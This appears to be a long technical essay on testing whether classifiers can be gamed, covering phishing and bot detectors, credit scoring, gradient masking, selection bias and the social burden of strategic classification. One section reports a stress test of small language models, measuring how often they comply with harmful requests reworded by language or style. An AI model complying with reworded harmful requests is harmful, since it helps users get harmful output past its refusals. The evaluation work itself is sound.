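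A gameable classifier can also pass because the check tests only small changes. The benchmark normally limits the total distance between the original and altered records to 0.5. Within that limit, one adversarially trained, TabNet-based phishing detector caught 91.8% of phishing addresses. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the limit to 5, it caught none. They acknowledge that nobody has compared the competing distance measures with human judgment, so there is no strong reason to prefer a particular one. A small limit leaves out large changes, which a phisher can make by registering a new address.

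#### Credit scoring with altered applications

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) limited its simulated attacks to features that loan applicants plausibly control. It used data from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, and allowed changes to income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, share of available credit in use, loan purpose and postcode. In preliminary tests without this limit, the AUC fell from about 0.90 to as low as 0.74. With the limit, attacks of the same strength left the AUC of all three types of model between 0.86 and 0.88. A lender that tested without the limit would have overestimated the damage several times over.

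The remaining changes are not entirely realistic. The debt-to-income ratio depends on income, but the attacks as described don't keep the two consistent. The gradient attacks also appear to leave loan purpose and postcode unchanged, because a small step would produce impossible values such as half a postcode. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks don't fully represent what is feasible, what borrowers want or what lenders verify.

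Niewzwaag and colleagues then retrained the models on a mixture of 80% unaltered and 20% altered applications. When the test used the same kind of gradient attack as the training, the AUC rose to between 0.95 and 0.98, above the 0.90 on honest applications. They explain that the attack shifts features by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognize. Because the attack pushes defaulters towards approval, the model can use the shift to identify them. Real applicants would exaggerate by different amounts, and some of those who exaggerate would repay.

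One retrained logistic regression caught 71.0% of defaulters when their applications were honest and 86.8% when they were altered. But a logistic regression is a weighted sum, so changes calculated from its own weights to favor approval can only reduce the number of defaulters it catches. The researchers therefore probably calculated the changes from another model, such as the one trained on honest applications. If so, the high AUCs measure resistance to people gaming the lender's old model, and applicants who learn how the new one works could do much better.

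Training against the gradient attacks gave almost no protection against a cruder attack that pushes randomly chosen features to their extremes. For logistic regression, the AUC under that attack was 0.855 with the training and 0.861 without it. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that testing a defense only against the attack it trained on overstates how well it would work in practice.

A lender can avoid some of these mistakes by checking its constraints against real records. If real applicants break a rule, the rule is wrong. If the same person's applications differ over time in ways that the model forbids, the model is probably too strict. The lender should also calculate the changes separately for each candidate, and include some changes that no candidate was trained on.

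### Missing the changes that work

Even with the right constraints, a search may miss a change that would fool the classifier. The table compares searches on five neural networks that detect phishing, all under the same constraints and distance limit. The last four columns give the percentage of phishing addresses that each network catches. The AUCs and the last column come from *Tabular Bench*, and the rest from the earlier study of attacks. The five networks appear to be the same in both sources, since their figures on unaltered data agree.

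| Network | AUC | Unaltered | Early gradient search | Improved gradient search | Gradient and genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 0.973 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.0 |
| VIME | 0.974 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 49.5 |
| TabNet | 0.986 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 11.0 |
| RLN | 0.984 | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| TabTransformer | 0.981 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 8.9 |

Suppose a company runs only the early search and requires that it overturn at most 5% of a classifier's correct flags. TabNet narrowly fails, at 5.2%. Of the other four, RLN has the highest AUC, and the search overturns only 1.7% of its correct flags, so the company chooses it. But the strongest search overturns 89% of RLN's correct flags. STG's AUC is 0.011 lower, but it would have kept more than five times as many correct flags under that search.

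The botnet data give a more extreme example. The improved gradient search overturned none of the five networks' correct flags. Adding the genetic search reduced the share of botnet connections that VIME caught from 95.1% to 40.8%. TabNet, which had the highest AUC of the five at 0.996, went from catching 96.0% to catching none. STG and TabTransformer lost nothing to either search, which is stronger evidence of robustness than withstanding the gradient search alone, but not proof.

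#### When the gradient disappears

A robustness check that searches with gradients can fail because of gradient masking, in which the gradient is zero or points the wrong way even though a successful change exists. The search misses that change, so the classifier passes the check. An attacker who doesn't use gradients may still find the change easily. For example, a decision tree's score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but changing an account can still move its score from one step to the next.

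In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found gradient masking in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They wanted to know whether a dishonest printing company could make bubbles that look empty to a person but count as votes. They tested common types of classifier, not the software in voting machines. One, a neural network called ResNet-20, was almost perfectly accurate on unaltered bubbles.

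They trained one version of ResNet-20 on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, and another on data that also contained artificial borderline marks. The table gives the percentage of bubbles that each version classified correctly under attack. The columns show how much the attacker could change each pixel, on a scale where 255 is the difference between black and white.

| Training data and check | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 255 |
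|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks, standard check | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear marks, corrected check | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| With borderline marks, standard check | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| With borderline marks, corrected check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard check's results can't be right. An attacker who can change every pixel by 255 can replace a filled bubble with a blank one, so no accurate classifier could keep a score of 100%. In the third row, the score rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the attacker gets more freedom, which is also impossible because an attacker allowed to change a pixel by 16 can always change it by only 4.

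Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem to rounding. The network produces a raw score for each category and converts the two scores into probabilities. For one borderline mark, the raw scores were 49.2 for "filled" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" is then roughly $e^{-97.8}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. The computer rounded it to 0 and the probability of "filled" to 1. The gradient that the search uses is proportional to

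$$\hat{y} - y,$$

where $\hat{y}$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ the correct ones. Here both were exactly (1, 0), so the gradient was zero and the search had no direction to follow. For a similar mark with raw scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the gradient was tiny but usable. The corrected check compares the raw scores directly, before this rounding can occur.

Researchers had associated gradient masking with special defenses against attack. As far as Mahmood and colleagues know, theirs is the first report of it in classifiers with no defense. The masking occurred because the network was very confident, so a developer can run into the problem without trying to hide anything.

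Masking also changed which classifier looked best. Among the six classifiers trained with borderline marks, ResNet-20 scored highest on the standard check when pixels could change by 16, but tied for last on the corrected check.

#### Settings that inflate the result

Masking can also come from the training settings. TRADES, a popular method of training robust classifiers, balances accuracy on unaltered data against stability under small changes. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who found that TRADES masks gradients under some settings of the learning rate, the number of cases processed at once, and the weight given to stability.

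A developer normally tries many values of these settings and keeps the classifier with the highest measured robustness. If some settings produce masking, this search will tend to find them, because a masked classifier can score as well on a weak check as a truly robust one.

Talluri also reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended classifiers in 2020, using a standard set of four different attacks. In all but one case, they measured lower robustness than the original researchers had, often by more than 10 percentage points. Even this set misses some weaknesses. A later attack designed for a different gradient problem outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended classifiers.

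A platform can look for the warning signs that exposed the ballot check. Giving the search more freedom should never reduce the number of flags it overturns. If the search is allowed to turn a bot's record into a copy of a human record that the classifier accepts, it should succeed every time. The platform can also test random changes, which don't rely on gradients. If they overturn a flag that the search failed to overturn, the search is too weak. The platform should then combine several kinds of search and count a flag as gameable if any of them overturns it.

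### Too few flags to game

A platform can test the right changes, find every one that evades the classifier, and still choose badly because it uses the wrong denominator to calculate the gameable share. If a classifier raises few flags, that share can be misleadingly low, just as a few expensive evasions can distort an average cost.

Suppose one detector flags 100 bots, 40 of them gameable. Its gameable share is 40%, and it has 60 secure catches, meaning bots it will flag whatever they do. Another detector flags 20 bots, one of them gameable. Its gameable share is 5%, but it has only 19 secure catches. A platform that caps the gameable share at 10% has to choose the second detector and let through 41 bots that the first would always catch.

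The AUC doesn't reveal the problem, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks accounts and not on how many it flags. The two detectors could even be the same classifier with different thresholds. Suppose it gives 100 bots these scores:

| Bots | Score | Lowest score they can reach | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.99 | 0.94 | Secure | Secure |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Secure | Gameable |
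| 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Secure | Not flagged |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Gameable | Not flagged |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 100 bots, and 40 of them can escape. With a threshold of 0.9, it flags 20, and one can escape. The scores are the same, so the AUC is too. Raising the threshold hasn't made any flag harder to overturn, since a bot that can't get its score below 0.9 can't get it below 0.5 either. The share of flagged bots that can escape falls from 40% to 5% only because the higher threshold removes most of the gameable flags, along with most of the secure ones.

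A weighted sum of AUC and gameable share fails in the same way as the cap. The AUCs are equal, so the sum ranks the higher threshold first whatever the weight. Listing the undominated candidates doesn't help either, because the detector with 19 secure catches dominates the one with 60 on these two measures.

The botnet results in *Tabular Bench* include a real example. After adversarial training, TabNet had an AUC of 0.978, and the attacks didn't overturn any of its correct flags. But it caught only 0.2% of botnet connections, or one of the roughly 400 in the test data. It ranked most botnet connections above legitimate ones but scored nearly all of both below the threshold. Its overall accuracy was still 99.3%, because more than 99% of connections are legitimate. Another version of TabNet had the third-highest AUC of the 60 botnet detectors but caught only 1.5% of botnet connections.

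Simonetto and colleagues tuned their networks to maximize AUC, which they chose partly because it doesn't depend on a threshold. They detected collapsed networks by measuring the correlation between predictions and true categories, which is zero when a classifier flags everything or nothing.

#### What to report with the share

Counting secure catches solves this problem, but a detector that flags every account would get a perfect count, because it catches every bot and can't be gamed. A platform therefore also needs to know how many legitimate cases each candidate flags. The phishing detectors in the table below show how much this matters. The last column is calculated from the recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) in *Tabular Bench*.

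| Detector | Phishing caught (%) | Still caught under attack (%) | Legitimate addresses flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIME, ordinary training | 92.5 | 49.5 | 7 |
| VIME, adversarial training | 93.4 | 69.8 | 8 |
| STG, ordinary training | 93.3 | 58.0 | 9 |
| STG, adversarial training | 94.3 | 90.0 | 22 |
| TabNet, ordinary training | 93.4 | 11.0 | 5 |
| TabNet, adversarial training | 99.5 | 91.8 | 59 |

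Adversarially trained TabNet has the most secure catches, but it also flags 59% of legitimate addresses, so hardly anyone could use it. Part of STG's large improvement probably comes from flagging more addresses of every kind, since its false alarms more than doubled. VIME's improvement is smaller but more convincing because its false alarms hardly changed.

A platform should therefore report five counts for each candidate: the bots in the test data, the bots caught, the gameable catches, the secure catches, and the humans flagged. Dividing the secure catches by all the bots in the data gives a percentage that can't be raised by flagging fewer accounts. If the data contain 200 bots, this percentage is 30% for the first invented detector and 9.5% for the second.

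With one gameable flag among only 20, the platform also can't tell whether the detector meets a 10% cap. If the 20 flagged bots are a random sample of those the detector would flag in use, the true share of gameable flags could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, at 95% confidence.

Suppose every candidate's threshold is set to flag the same percentage of humans. Choosing the candidate with the most secure catches is then the same as choosing the one that would be most accurate after gaming, if every operator who can escape does so.

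## Does a passing result survive a wide search and different assumptions?

Even a sound check measures the gameable share on a limited number of accounts, so part of any result is luck. A platform that checks hundreds of candidates and keeps one that did well will tend to keep a lucky one, an effect called the winner's curse. A pass can also depend on a single doubtful assumption in the interaction model, and collecting more accounts will not reveal that.

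### How 204 bad candidates can pass

Suppose a platform has 901 candidates, and every one of them has a true gameable share of 12%. It checks each candidate on 200 flagged accounts and keeps those with a reported share of 10% or less. On average a candidate has 24 gameable flags among its 200, but the number varies with the accounts that happen to be in the sample. The chance of finding 20 or fewer is

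$$\Pr(X \le 20) = \sum_{k=0}^{20}\binom{200}{k}\,0.12^k\,0.88^{200-k} \approx 0.227,$$

so about 204 candidates pass, although none should. Their reported shares average 9.0%. If the platform picks the most accurate of them, it will believe that about 9% of its flags are gameable when the true figure is 12%. Picking the candidate with the lowest reported share would mislead it more. If each candidate's luck is independent, the lowest of the 901 reported shares averages about 5.3%.

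*Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) explains that an estimate can be right on average for every candidate and still be too favorable for the one selected.

The conflict between accuracy and resistance to gaming makes the problem worse. Suppose most of the candidates have a true share of 8%, and ten slightly more accurate ones have 12%. If chance affects each candidate's result independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one of those ten passes. If one does, the platform will prefer it to all the candidates that really meet the cap, because it is more accurate.

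A larger sample helps a lot. With 800 flagged accounts instead of 200, only about 4% of the 12% candidates would pass, or 39 of the 901. Testing fewer candidates helps less. Going from 901 independent results to 10 only roughly halves the average error in the lowest one, from about 6.7 percentage points too low to about 3.5.

### Overfitting the validation set

The winner's curse can also lead a developer to a worse classifier. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with artificial data, for which they could compute the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each and tuned a classifier's settings on each to minimize cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to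 rise, because the later adjustments fitted quirks of the sample.

They found the same problem when they compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has two settings to tune, and the flexible version has a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. In practice, the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version was clearly better on only one. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training cases, the flexible version looked better during tuning, with a squared error of 37.0 against 42.6, but it misclassified 22.8% of patients in the test data, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

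Cawley and Talbot conclude that a selection measure needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be unbiased. The settings they chose using validation sets of 256 cases clustered more tightly around the best settings than those they chose using 64. They expect the most overfitting when data are scarce and there are many settings to tune. A platform faces these conditions if its candidates raise only a few hundred flags each.

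Selecting features one at a time adds to the risk. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) shows that the bias from one selection may be negligible but is likely to compound over a series of selections that each build on the last. Zhang and colleagues' forward search for 100 spam words makes 100 such selections in a row.

### When the candidates resemble each other

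The 5.3% figure assumed that each candidate's luck was independent of the others', but candidates that a platform builds from the same data are usually similar. If all 901 were identical, they would all pass or all fail. The average number of passes would still be 204, but 77% of the time no candidate would pass, and the platform would correctly conclude that it had nothing suitable.

Most real cases are in between. If the reported shares of any two candidates have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the lowest share is roughly $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about a third, and the lowest of the 901 shares averages just under 10% instead of 5.3%. Similarity doesn't reduce the sampling error that all the candidates share. If the sample happens to contain unusually few gameable accounts, every candidate looks too good.

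Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured the similarity of 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large image dataset, by counting how often two of them were both right or both wrong about an image. The average was 85%, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Classifiers from a large random search over settings were also very similar. The researchers offer this similarity as one reason why years of reusing the same test images have done little damage.

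The candidates in the Twitter experiment were regressions on the same features with different penalty settings, so many of them are probably near-copies, and the search was narrower than one across 901 distinct models. The ImageNet result applies only partly here, because it comes from 50,000 test images and concerns whether models make the same mistakes. Two bot detectors could make the same mistakes while relying on different features, one of which is much easier to change.

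In the experiment, the classifier that Cheon and colleagues chose with the exact interaction model, instead of a convex relaxation of it, had a gameable share of 9.3% on the validation accounts and 9.9% on the test accounts, and its AUC went from 0.734 to 0.727. These small changes are some evidence that the search did not exaggerate the result much, but they don't establish that the true share is below the 10% cap. Even if the test set had contained all 3,431 accounts in the data and the classifier had flagged every one, a 95% upper bound on the share would be almost 11%.

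### Remedies and what they cost

#### A fresh test set

The platform can measure the winner's gameable share on fresh test accounts, just as it does with the AUC. Unlike the AUC, the gameable share doesn't require accounts whose correct category is known, because it counts all flags, correct or not. A platform with millions of unlabeled accounts can therefore get a large fresh sample just by running the check on them.

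The test set works only once, because a platform that tests one runner-up after another on the same accounts until one passes is using those accounts as a second validation set.

#### A confidence bound below the cap

The platform can also require the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of gameable flags, not just the reported share, to be below 10%. With 200 flagged accounts, this allows at most 12 gameable flags, or 6%. A classifier with a true share of 12% would pass only 0.35% of the time, but if the platform tested 901 such classifiers, about three would pass.

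This test also fails some candidates that meet the 10% cap. A candidate with a true share of 8% would pass only 18% of the time. The closer a candidate's true share is to the cap, the more data it takes to show that it is below. For an 80% chance of passing, a candidate with a true share of 5% needs about 200 flagged accounts, and one with a true share of 9% needs about 5,400.

#### A correction for multiple tests

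If the platform wants to certify candidates on the same accounts it searches with, it has to account for the number of tests. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate as a separate hypothesis that its risk exceeds the cap. For the gameable share, the p-value of candidate $j$ is the chance of finding so few gameable flags if its true share were exactly at the cap $\varepsilon$:

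$$p_j = \Pr\left(\text{Bin}(n, \varepsilon) \le k_j\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of flagged accounts and $k_j$ the number of gameable flags. The Bonferroni correction certifies a candidate only if $p_j \le \delta/N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. The chance of certifying any candidate that exceeds the cap is then at most $\delta$, however similar the candidates are. The platform may pick the certified candidate with the highest AUC, even if it measured the AUC on the same accounts. The guarantee covers only the gameable share, so the winner's AUC may still be flattering.

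With 901 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, each p-value must be below about 0.000055. The table shows what each requirement means for 200 flagged accounts and a 10% cap.

| Requirement | Gameable flags allowed | Expected passes among 901 candidates at 12% | Chance that a candidate at 5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported share of at most 10% | 20 | 204 | over 99% |
| 95% upper bound below 10% | 12 | 3 | 80% |
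| Bonferroni correction | 5 | 0.001 | 6% |

The correction rejects nearly every candidate, including most of those with half the permitted share. If the platform used 100 of the flagged accounts to pick a winner and tested only that winner on the other 100, a winner with a true share of 5% would pass 44% of the time.

Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a less wasteful method called fixed sequence testing. Before looking at the accounts used for the test, the platform lists the candidates from most to least promising, perhaps starting with those that rely least on changeable features. It then tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and certifies every candidate that passes before the first failure. This works because testing stops if the first candidate that truly exceeds the cap fails, so the platform can make a mistake only by passing that one. However, one unlucky failure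 near the top ends the search, so the researchers also describe a version that starts at several places in the list and divides the 5% among those starting points.

These remedies address only luck and cannot correct a wrong interaction model. In the Twitter experiment, the classifier chosen with a convex relaxation still had a reported share of 0.0% on the fresh test accounts, because the test used the same relaxation as the search. Its actual share was 57.1%.

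### Testing under several interaction models

People who know a platform well may still disagree about what its users can change. The Twitter model assumes that an account's tweet count never falls, but operators can delete tweets. It also fixes the follower milestones, although fake followers are for sale. Cheon and colleagues suggest running the test once for each plausible model. A bot flag then passes only if

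$$\max_{I \in \mathcal{I}} \; p_I < \alpha,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of plausible models and $p_I$ is the p-value under model $I$. In other words, the flag has to pass under all of them. Only one model needs to be realistic for operators to exploit it, so a pass under the others is no protection.

This rule needs no correction for testing under several models. If the flag is gameable under one of them, the platform would mistake it for safe only if it wrongly passed under that model, which happens at most 5% of the time, and also passed under all the others. Adding models can therefore only lower the risk of a wrong pass. A platform with hundreds of candidates still has to correct for the number of candidates.

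In lending, the danger is a rejection that an applicant cannot change, so Cheon and colleagues raise a warning if the test finds such a rejection under any plausible model. Each extra model adds another chance of a false alarm, and they correct the p-values for this.

Their analysis of a score that the UK uses to prioritize liver transplants shows how much the result can depend on the model. Part of the score predicts how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and that prediction should not rise when the patient gets cancer. The researchers simulated 1,000 patients and tried three models of how their features would change with cancer. In the first, cancer changed only the features that describe the cancer. The second added natural variation in laboratory values, and the third added complications such as kidney problems. Among patients aged 40 to 59, the prediction rose for about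 10% under the model with laboratory variation and for over 50% under each of the others. After the correction, only 12% still counted as violations under at least one model.

However, the printed settings of this test cannot be right. The paper gives 30 draws per patient and a 1% threshold, but by its own formula, a test at that threshold needs at least 299 draws to detect anything.

Testing several narrow models separately is also safer than merging them into one generous model. Merging can dilute the changes that work and so hide a problem, as in the earlier example with tweets and replies.

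A platform must also decide how to combine results from different models of what operators can do. Suppose 9 of 100 flags are gameable under one model and 8 under another, with 5 gameable under both, so 12 are gameable under at least one. If only one of the models can be true, the worst possible share is 9%, which meets a 10% cap. If some operators can do what the first model describes and others can do what the second describes, 12% is the safer figure.

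### Finding the assumption that matters

When a classifier passes under one model and fails under another, the platform will want to know which assumption caused the change. Cheon and colleagues give an algorithm that relaxes a constraint and compares the results. For each account, it draws changes from the relaxed set and marks those the original constraints also allow. It then runs the classifier on the points each version allows. Because both versions share the same draws, any difference comes from the newly allowed points rather than from chance differences between samples.

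If the platform repeats this for one constraint at a time, it might get results like these (the numbers are invented):

| Constraint relaxed | Gameable share |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Tweet count can fall | 10% |
| Tweet count can exceed 35,000 | 9% |
| Account can gain follower milestones | 41% |

The passing result depends almost entirely on the assumption that operators cannot get more followers, while the cap on tweets hardly matters. The platform should find out what fake followers cost, or build a candidate that relies less on the milestones.

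Relaxing a constraint can also lower the measured responsiveness, so the platform should look at the new points separately. Any that succeed evade the classifier in a way the original model ruled out. Relaxing one constraint at a time can still miss two constraints that matter only together. If a bot needs both more followers and fewer tweets to pass as human, relaxing either constraint alone will change nothing. Testing every pair would catch this but takes much longer, since ten constraints make 45 pairs.

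### Language models that refuse harmful requests

Cheon and colleagues applied the same method to four small open-weight language models, using a benchmark of 440 harmful requests that a model should refuse. A user who rewords a refused request without changing what it asks for is much like a bot that changes its features. The researchers treated each of four general kinds of rewording, such as a change of language or writing style, as an interaction model. Another language model judged whether each answer complied. The requirement was an average compliance rate below 40%.

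On the original requests, OLMo 2 7B complied 22.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 27.7%, so a developer who looked only at this baseline would choose OLMo. But of the two, only Llama stayed below the 40% limit under all four rewordings, so a developer who required a pass under every rewording would choose Llama.

The comparison may have been slightly harder on OLMo. Cheon and colleagues calculated each model's sample size from its baseline, giving 79 answers for OLMo and 159 for Llama. If the tests used exactly those numbers, the highest compliance rate on reworded requests that would pass was about 30% for OLMo and 33% for Llama. With a true compliance rate of 35%, OLMo would pass about 23% of the time and Llama about 36%. A failed test also doesn't prove that OLMo's true rate was above 40%, only that the data could not rule it out. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence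 of how current models respond to rewording.

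## How much accuracy is worth giving up, and can the trade-off be eased?

A platform can choose between an accurate detector and a less gameable one by estimating how many bots each will catch once operators react. Suppose detector A catches 80% of bots and detector B catches 75% (both figures are invented), and both flag the same percentage of humans. A's gameable share is 57.1%, the actual figure for the classifier that Cheon and colleagues chose with a convex relaxation, and B's is 9.9%, the actual figure for the one they chose with the exact interaction model.

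### The break-even point

If a fraction $g$ of bots games successfully wherever it can, the two detectors catch

$$0.80\,(1 - 0.571g) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.75\,(1 - 0.099g)$$

of all bots.

| Bots that game wherever they can | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | **80.0%** | 75.0% |
| 5% | **77.7%** | 74.6% |
| 25% | 68.6% | **73.1%** |
| 50% | 57.2% | **71.3%** |
| 100% | 34.3% | **67.6%** |

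The two are equal at a $g$ of about 13%. For any two detectors with recalls $r_A$ and $r_B$ and gameable shares $s_A$ and $s_B$, the break-even point is

$$g^* = \frac{r_A - r_B}{r_A s_A - r_B s_B}.$$

A platform that chooses B catches at most 5 fewer bots per hundred than it would have with A, which happens if nobody games, while one that chooses A can catch as many as 33 fewer than with B if everybody does. Because both formulas are linear in $g$, a platform that cares about the expected number of bots caught needs only its average estimate of $g$, weighted by probability. If it thinks there is a 75% chance that $g$ is 2% and a 25% chance that it is 60%, the average is 16.5%, so it should choose B even though A will probably turn out to be better.

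The same reasoning gives the weight to use when subtracting gameable catches from recall in a weighted sum. Recall after gaming is $r - g \cdot rs$, where $rs$ is the number of gameable catches divided by all bots, so the weight should be $g$. At $g = 30\%$, removing ten gameable catches per hundred bots is worth three points of recall. The weight should be higher if a bot that games the detector does more harm than one the detector simply missed, perhaps because it posts thousands of extra tweets to get through. If the gaming bot does twice the harm, the break-even point between A and B falls to 6.5%.

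To set a cap, the platform can start from the worst result it could accept. Suppose it must catch at least 60% of bots even if half of them game. A detector with recall $r$ then needs a gameable share of at most

$$\frac{1 - 0.6/r}{0.5},$$

which is 50% for A and 40% for B. A fails and B passes easily. The cap is stricter for B because B catches fewer bots to begin with, so a single cap for all candidates is only an approximation.

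All of this depends on accurate estimates of the gameable shares. If B's actual share were 30%, the break-even point would rise to 22%. The faulty check in the Twitter experiment gave a share of 0.0% for the classifier used here as A, and a platform relying on that figure would prefer A at every value of $g$. An operator who knows the detector may also overturn some of the flags classed as safe under the 5% responsiveness threshold.

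### Estimating how many bots will game

An experiment would measure $g$ better than ordinary records, in which a bot that games successfully looks like a human. Suppose reviewers confirm 800 bots whose flags are gameable. The platform restricts 400 of them, so that their operators notice, and leaves the other 400 alone. Three months later, 60 of the restricted bots and 20 of the others pass as human. Those 20 passed because their activity changed for ordinary reasons, so the restriction led about 40 in 400, or 10%, to game successfully. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14%, which includes the break-even point, so even this experiment would not show which classifier to choose.

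An estimate made before deployment may also be too low, because people learn how to game the classifier. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), Milli, Miller and colleagues give the example of self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

The rule itself can also make gaming cheaper. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of US colleges that stopped requiring test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A widely used bot detector could likewise create a market for software that defeats it.

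The fraction of bots that game, $g$, can rise even if no operator learns anything. Suppose 5% of bots game, and detector A removes every bot it catches. About 66% of the gaming bots survive, compared with 20% of the rest, so gaming bots make up about 15% of the survivors. If operators replace their lost accounts with copies of the survivors, $g$ passes the break-even point after one round.

If $g$ rises steadily from 0 to 40% over a year, A is the better detector for the first four months, but B catches more bots over the whole year. A platform could start with A and switch to B, as long as it measures $g$ often enough to notice when B becomes better.

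### Who pays for resistance to gaming

The break-even calculation counts only the institution's mistakes. When a lender or a school makes its rule harder to game, honest applicants may have to do more to get accepted. Milli and colleagues measure this as the social burden,

$$B_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x' : f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\middle|\; y = 1\right],$$

which is the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to be accepted. It is zero for anyone the classifier accepts as they are. For people who find acceptance too expensive and give up, the formula still counts the cost that stopped them.

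If changing an applicant's features doesn't change whether they are qualified, a better-looking record always takes more money or effort to reach, and making a record look worse takes none, then every classifier is equivalent to a threshold on the probability that an applicant is qualified, given their original features. An institution that ignores gaming accepts everyone who appears at least 50% likely to be qualified, while one that expects gaming sets a higher threshold.

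To see what the higher threshold does, suppose applicants' probabilities of being qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1, acceptance is worth 1 to each of them, and the burden of appearing 0.25 more likely to be qualified cancels that benefit. No applicant will then raise their apparent probability by more than 0.25.

| Threshold | Accuracy after gaming | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 0.17 |
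| 0.625 | 73.4% | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 75.0% | 0.56 |

At a threshold of 0.5, everyone from 0.25 upwards gets in, including many who are probably unqualified. At 0.75, only people from 0.5 upwards get in, which is exactly the group the institution wants. But someone at 0.6, who would have got in at the lower threshold without spending anything, now has to spend 0.6.

Milli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any threshold that gives the institution higher accuracy after gaming than the ordinary threshold also increases the social burden. Past the most accurate threshold, accuracy falls and the burden keeps rising.

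However, the last gains in accuracy add disproportionately more burden. In the table, moving from 0.5 to 0.625 achieves three quarters of the available accuracy gain and adds 40% of the extra burden. An institution that insists on the last 1.6 points imposes the remaining 60%.

#### Unequal burdens and credit scores

The burden can also differ between groups. Qualified members of one group may look less qualified. In an example from Milli and colleagues, an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications. Errors may indicate carelessness in a native speaker, but a careful non-native speaker may make them too. The same change may also be harder for one group to make. A wealthy person who wants to look influential on social media can buy followers, while others have to attract them. The researchers prove that a higher threshold widens the gap between the groups' burdens in the first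 case, and never narrows it when the groups differ only in how hard the change is.

They illustrated this with 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100. A borrower counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. The researchers assumed that each extra point costs every borrower the same amount $\alpha$ and calculated the gap at every threshold. The gap grew as the threshold rose, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

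This follows directly from the scores. With a constant cost per point, the gap at threshold $\tau$ is

$$\alpha \int_0^{\tau} \left[F_{\text{Black}}(s) - F_{\text{white}}(s)\right] ds,$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of a group's repaying borrowers who score $s$ or less. Suppose 40% of the Black borrowers who would repay score below the lender's threshold, and 15% of the white ones. (These percentages are invented.) Raising the threshold by one point means that each of these people needs one more point, which adds 0.40 points to the average burden of the first group and 0.15 to that of the second.

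The study is good evidence that creditworthy Black borrowers would bear more of the burden, but it doesn't measure how large the burden is. The data don't track borrowers' attempts to raise their scores, and the researchers describe their cost model as coarse. They think the real difference may be larger, because the wage gap makes it harder for Black borrowers to pay down debt by earning more.

#### The institution's case

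An institution can reply that gaming also harms honest people. Lenders that lose money on bad loans may charge everyone higher interest. Milli and colleagues discuss organizations that use machine learning to distribute disaster aid. People in need may find it very hard to change their records, so a high threshold would be cruel. But every undeserving person who games the system takes aid that someone else needs. The researchers recommend a threshold between the two extremes.

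They also accept that the burden may be justified if the classifier leads unqualified people to become qualified. This argument applies better to a lender that rewards paying off debt than to a school that rewards buying books.

With a bot detector, the honest people harmed are the humans it wrongly flags. If they can change the same things as bots, then about 11 of 20 wrongly flagged humans could get the flag removed under A by changing their activity, but only about 2 could under B. A platform that switches to B therefore needs a better appeals process. The switch seems worth that extra work if all bots game the detector, since B then catches twice as many, but not if hardly any do.

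### Audits of fakeable features

So far the institution could only choose how much weight to give each feature. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) also lets it check whether what people report is true. The institution announces how likely it is to detect faking in each feature and what happens to people it catches.

In one example, a lender judges applicants by income, a credential and self-reported assets. An applicant can fake income or assets, or become more creditworthy by raising their income or earning the credential. Acceptance is worth 1, rejection 0 and getting caught −1, so getting caught leaves an applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. The expected cost of faking a feature is therefore the cost of the fake plus 2 times the probability of detection.

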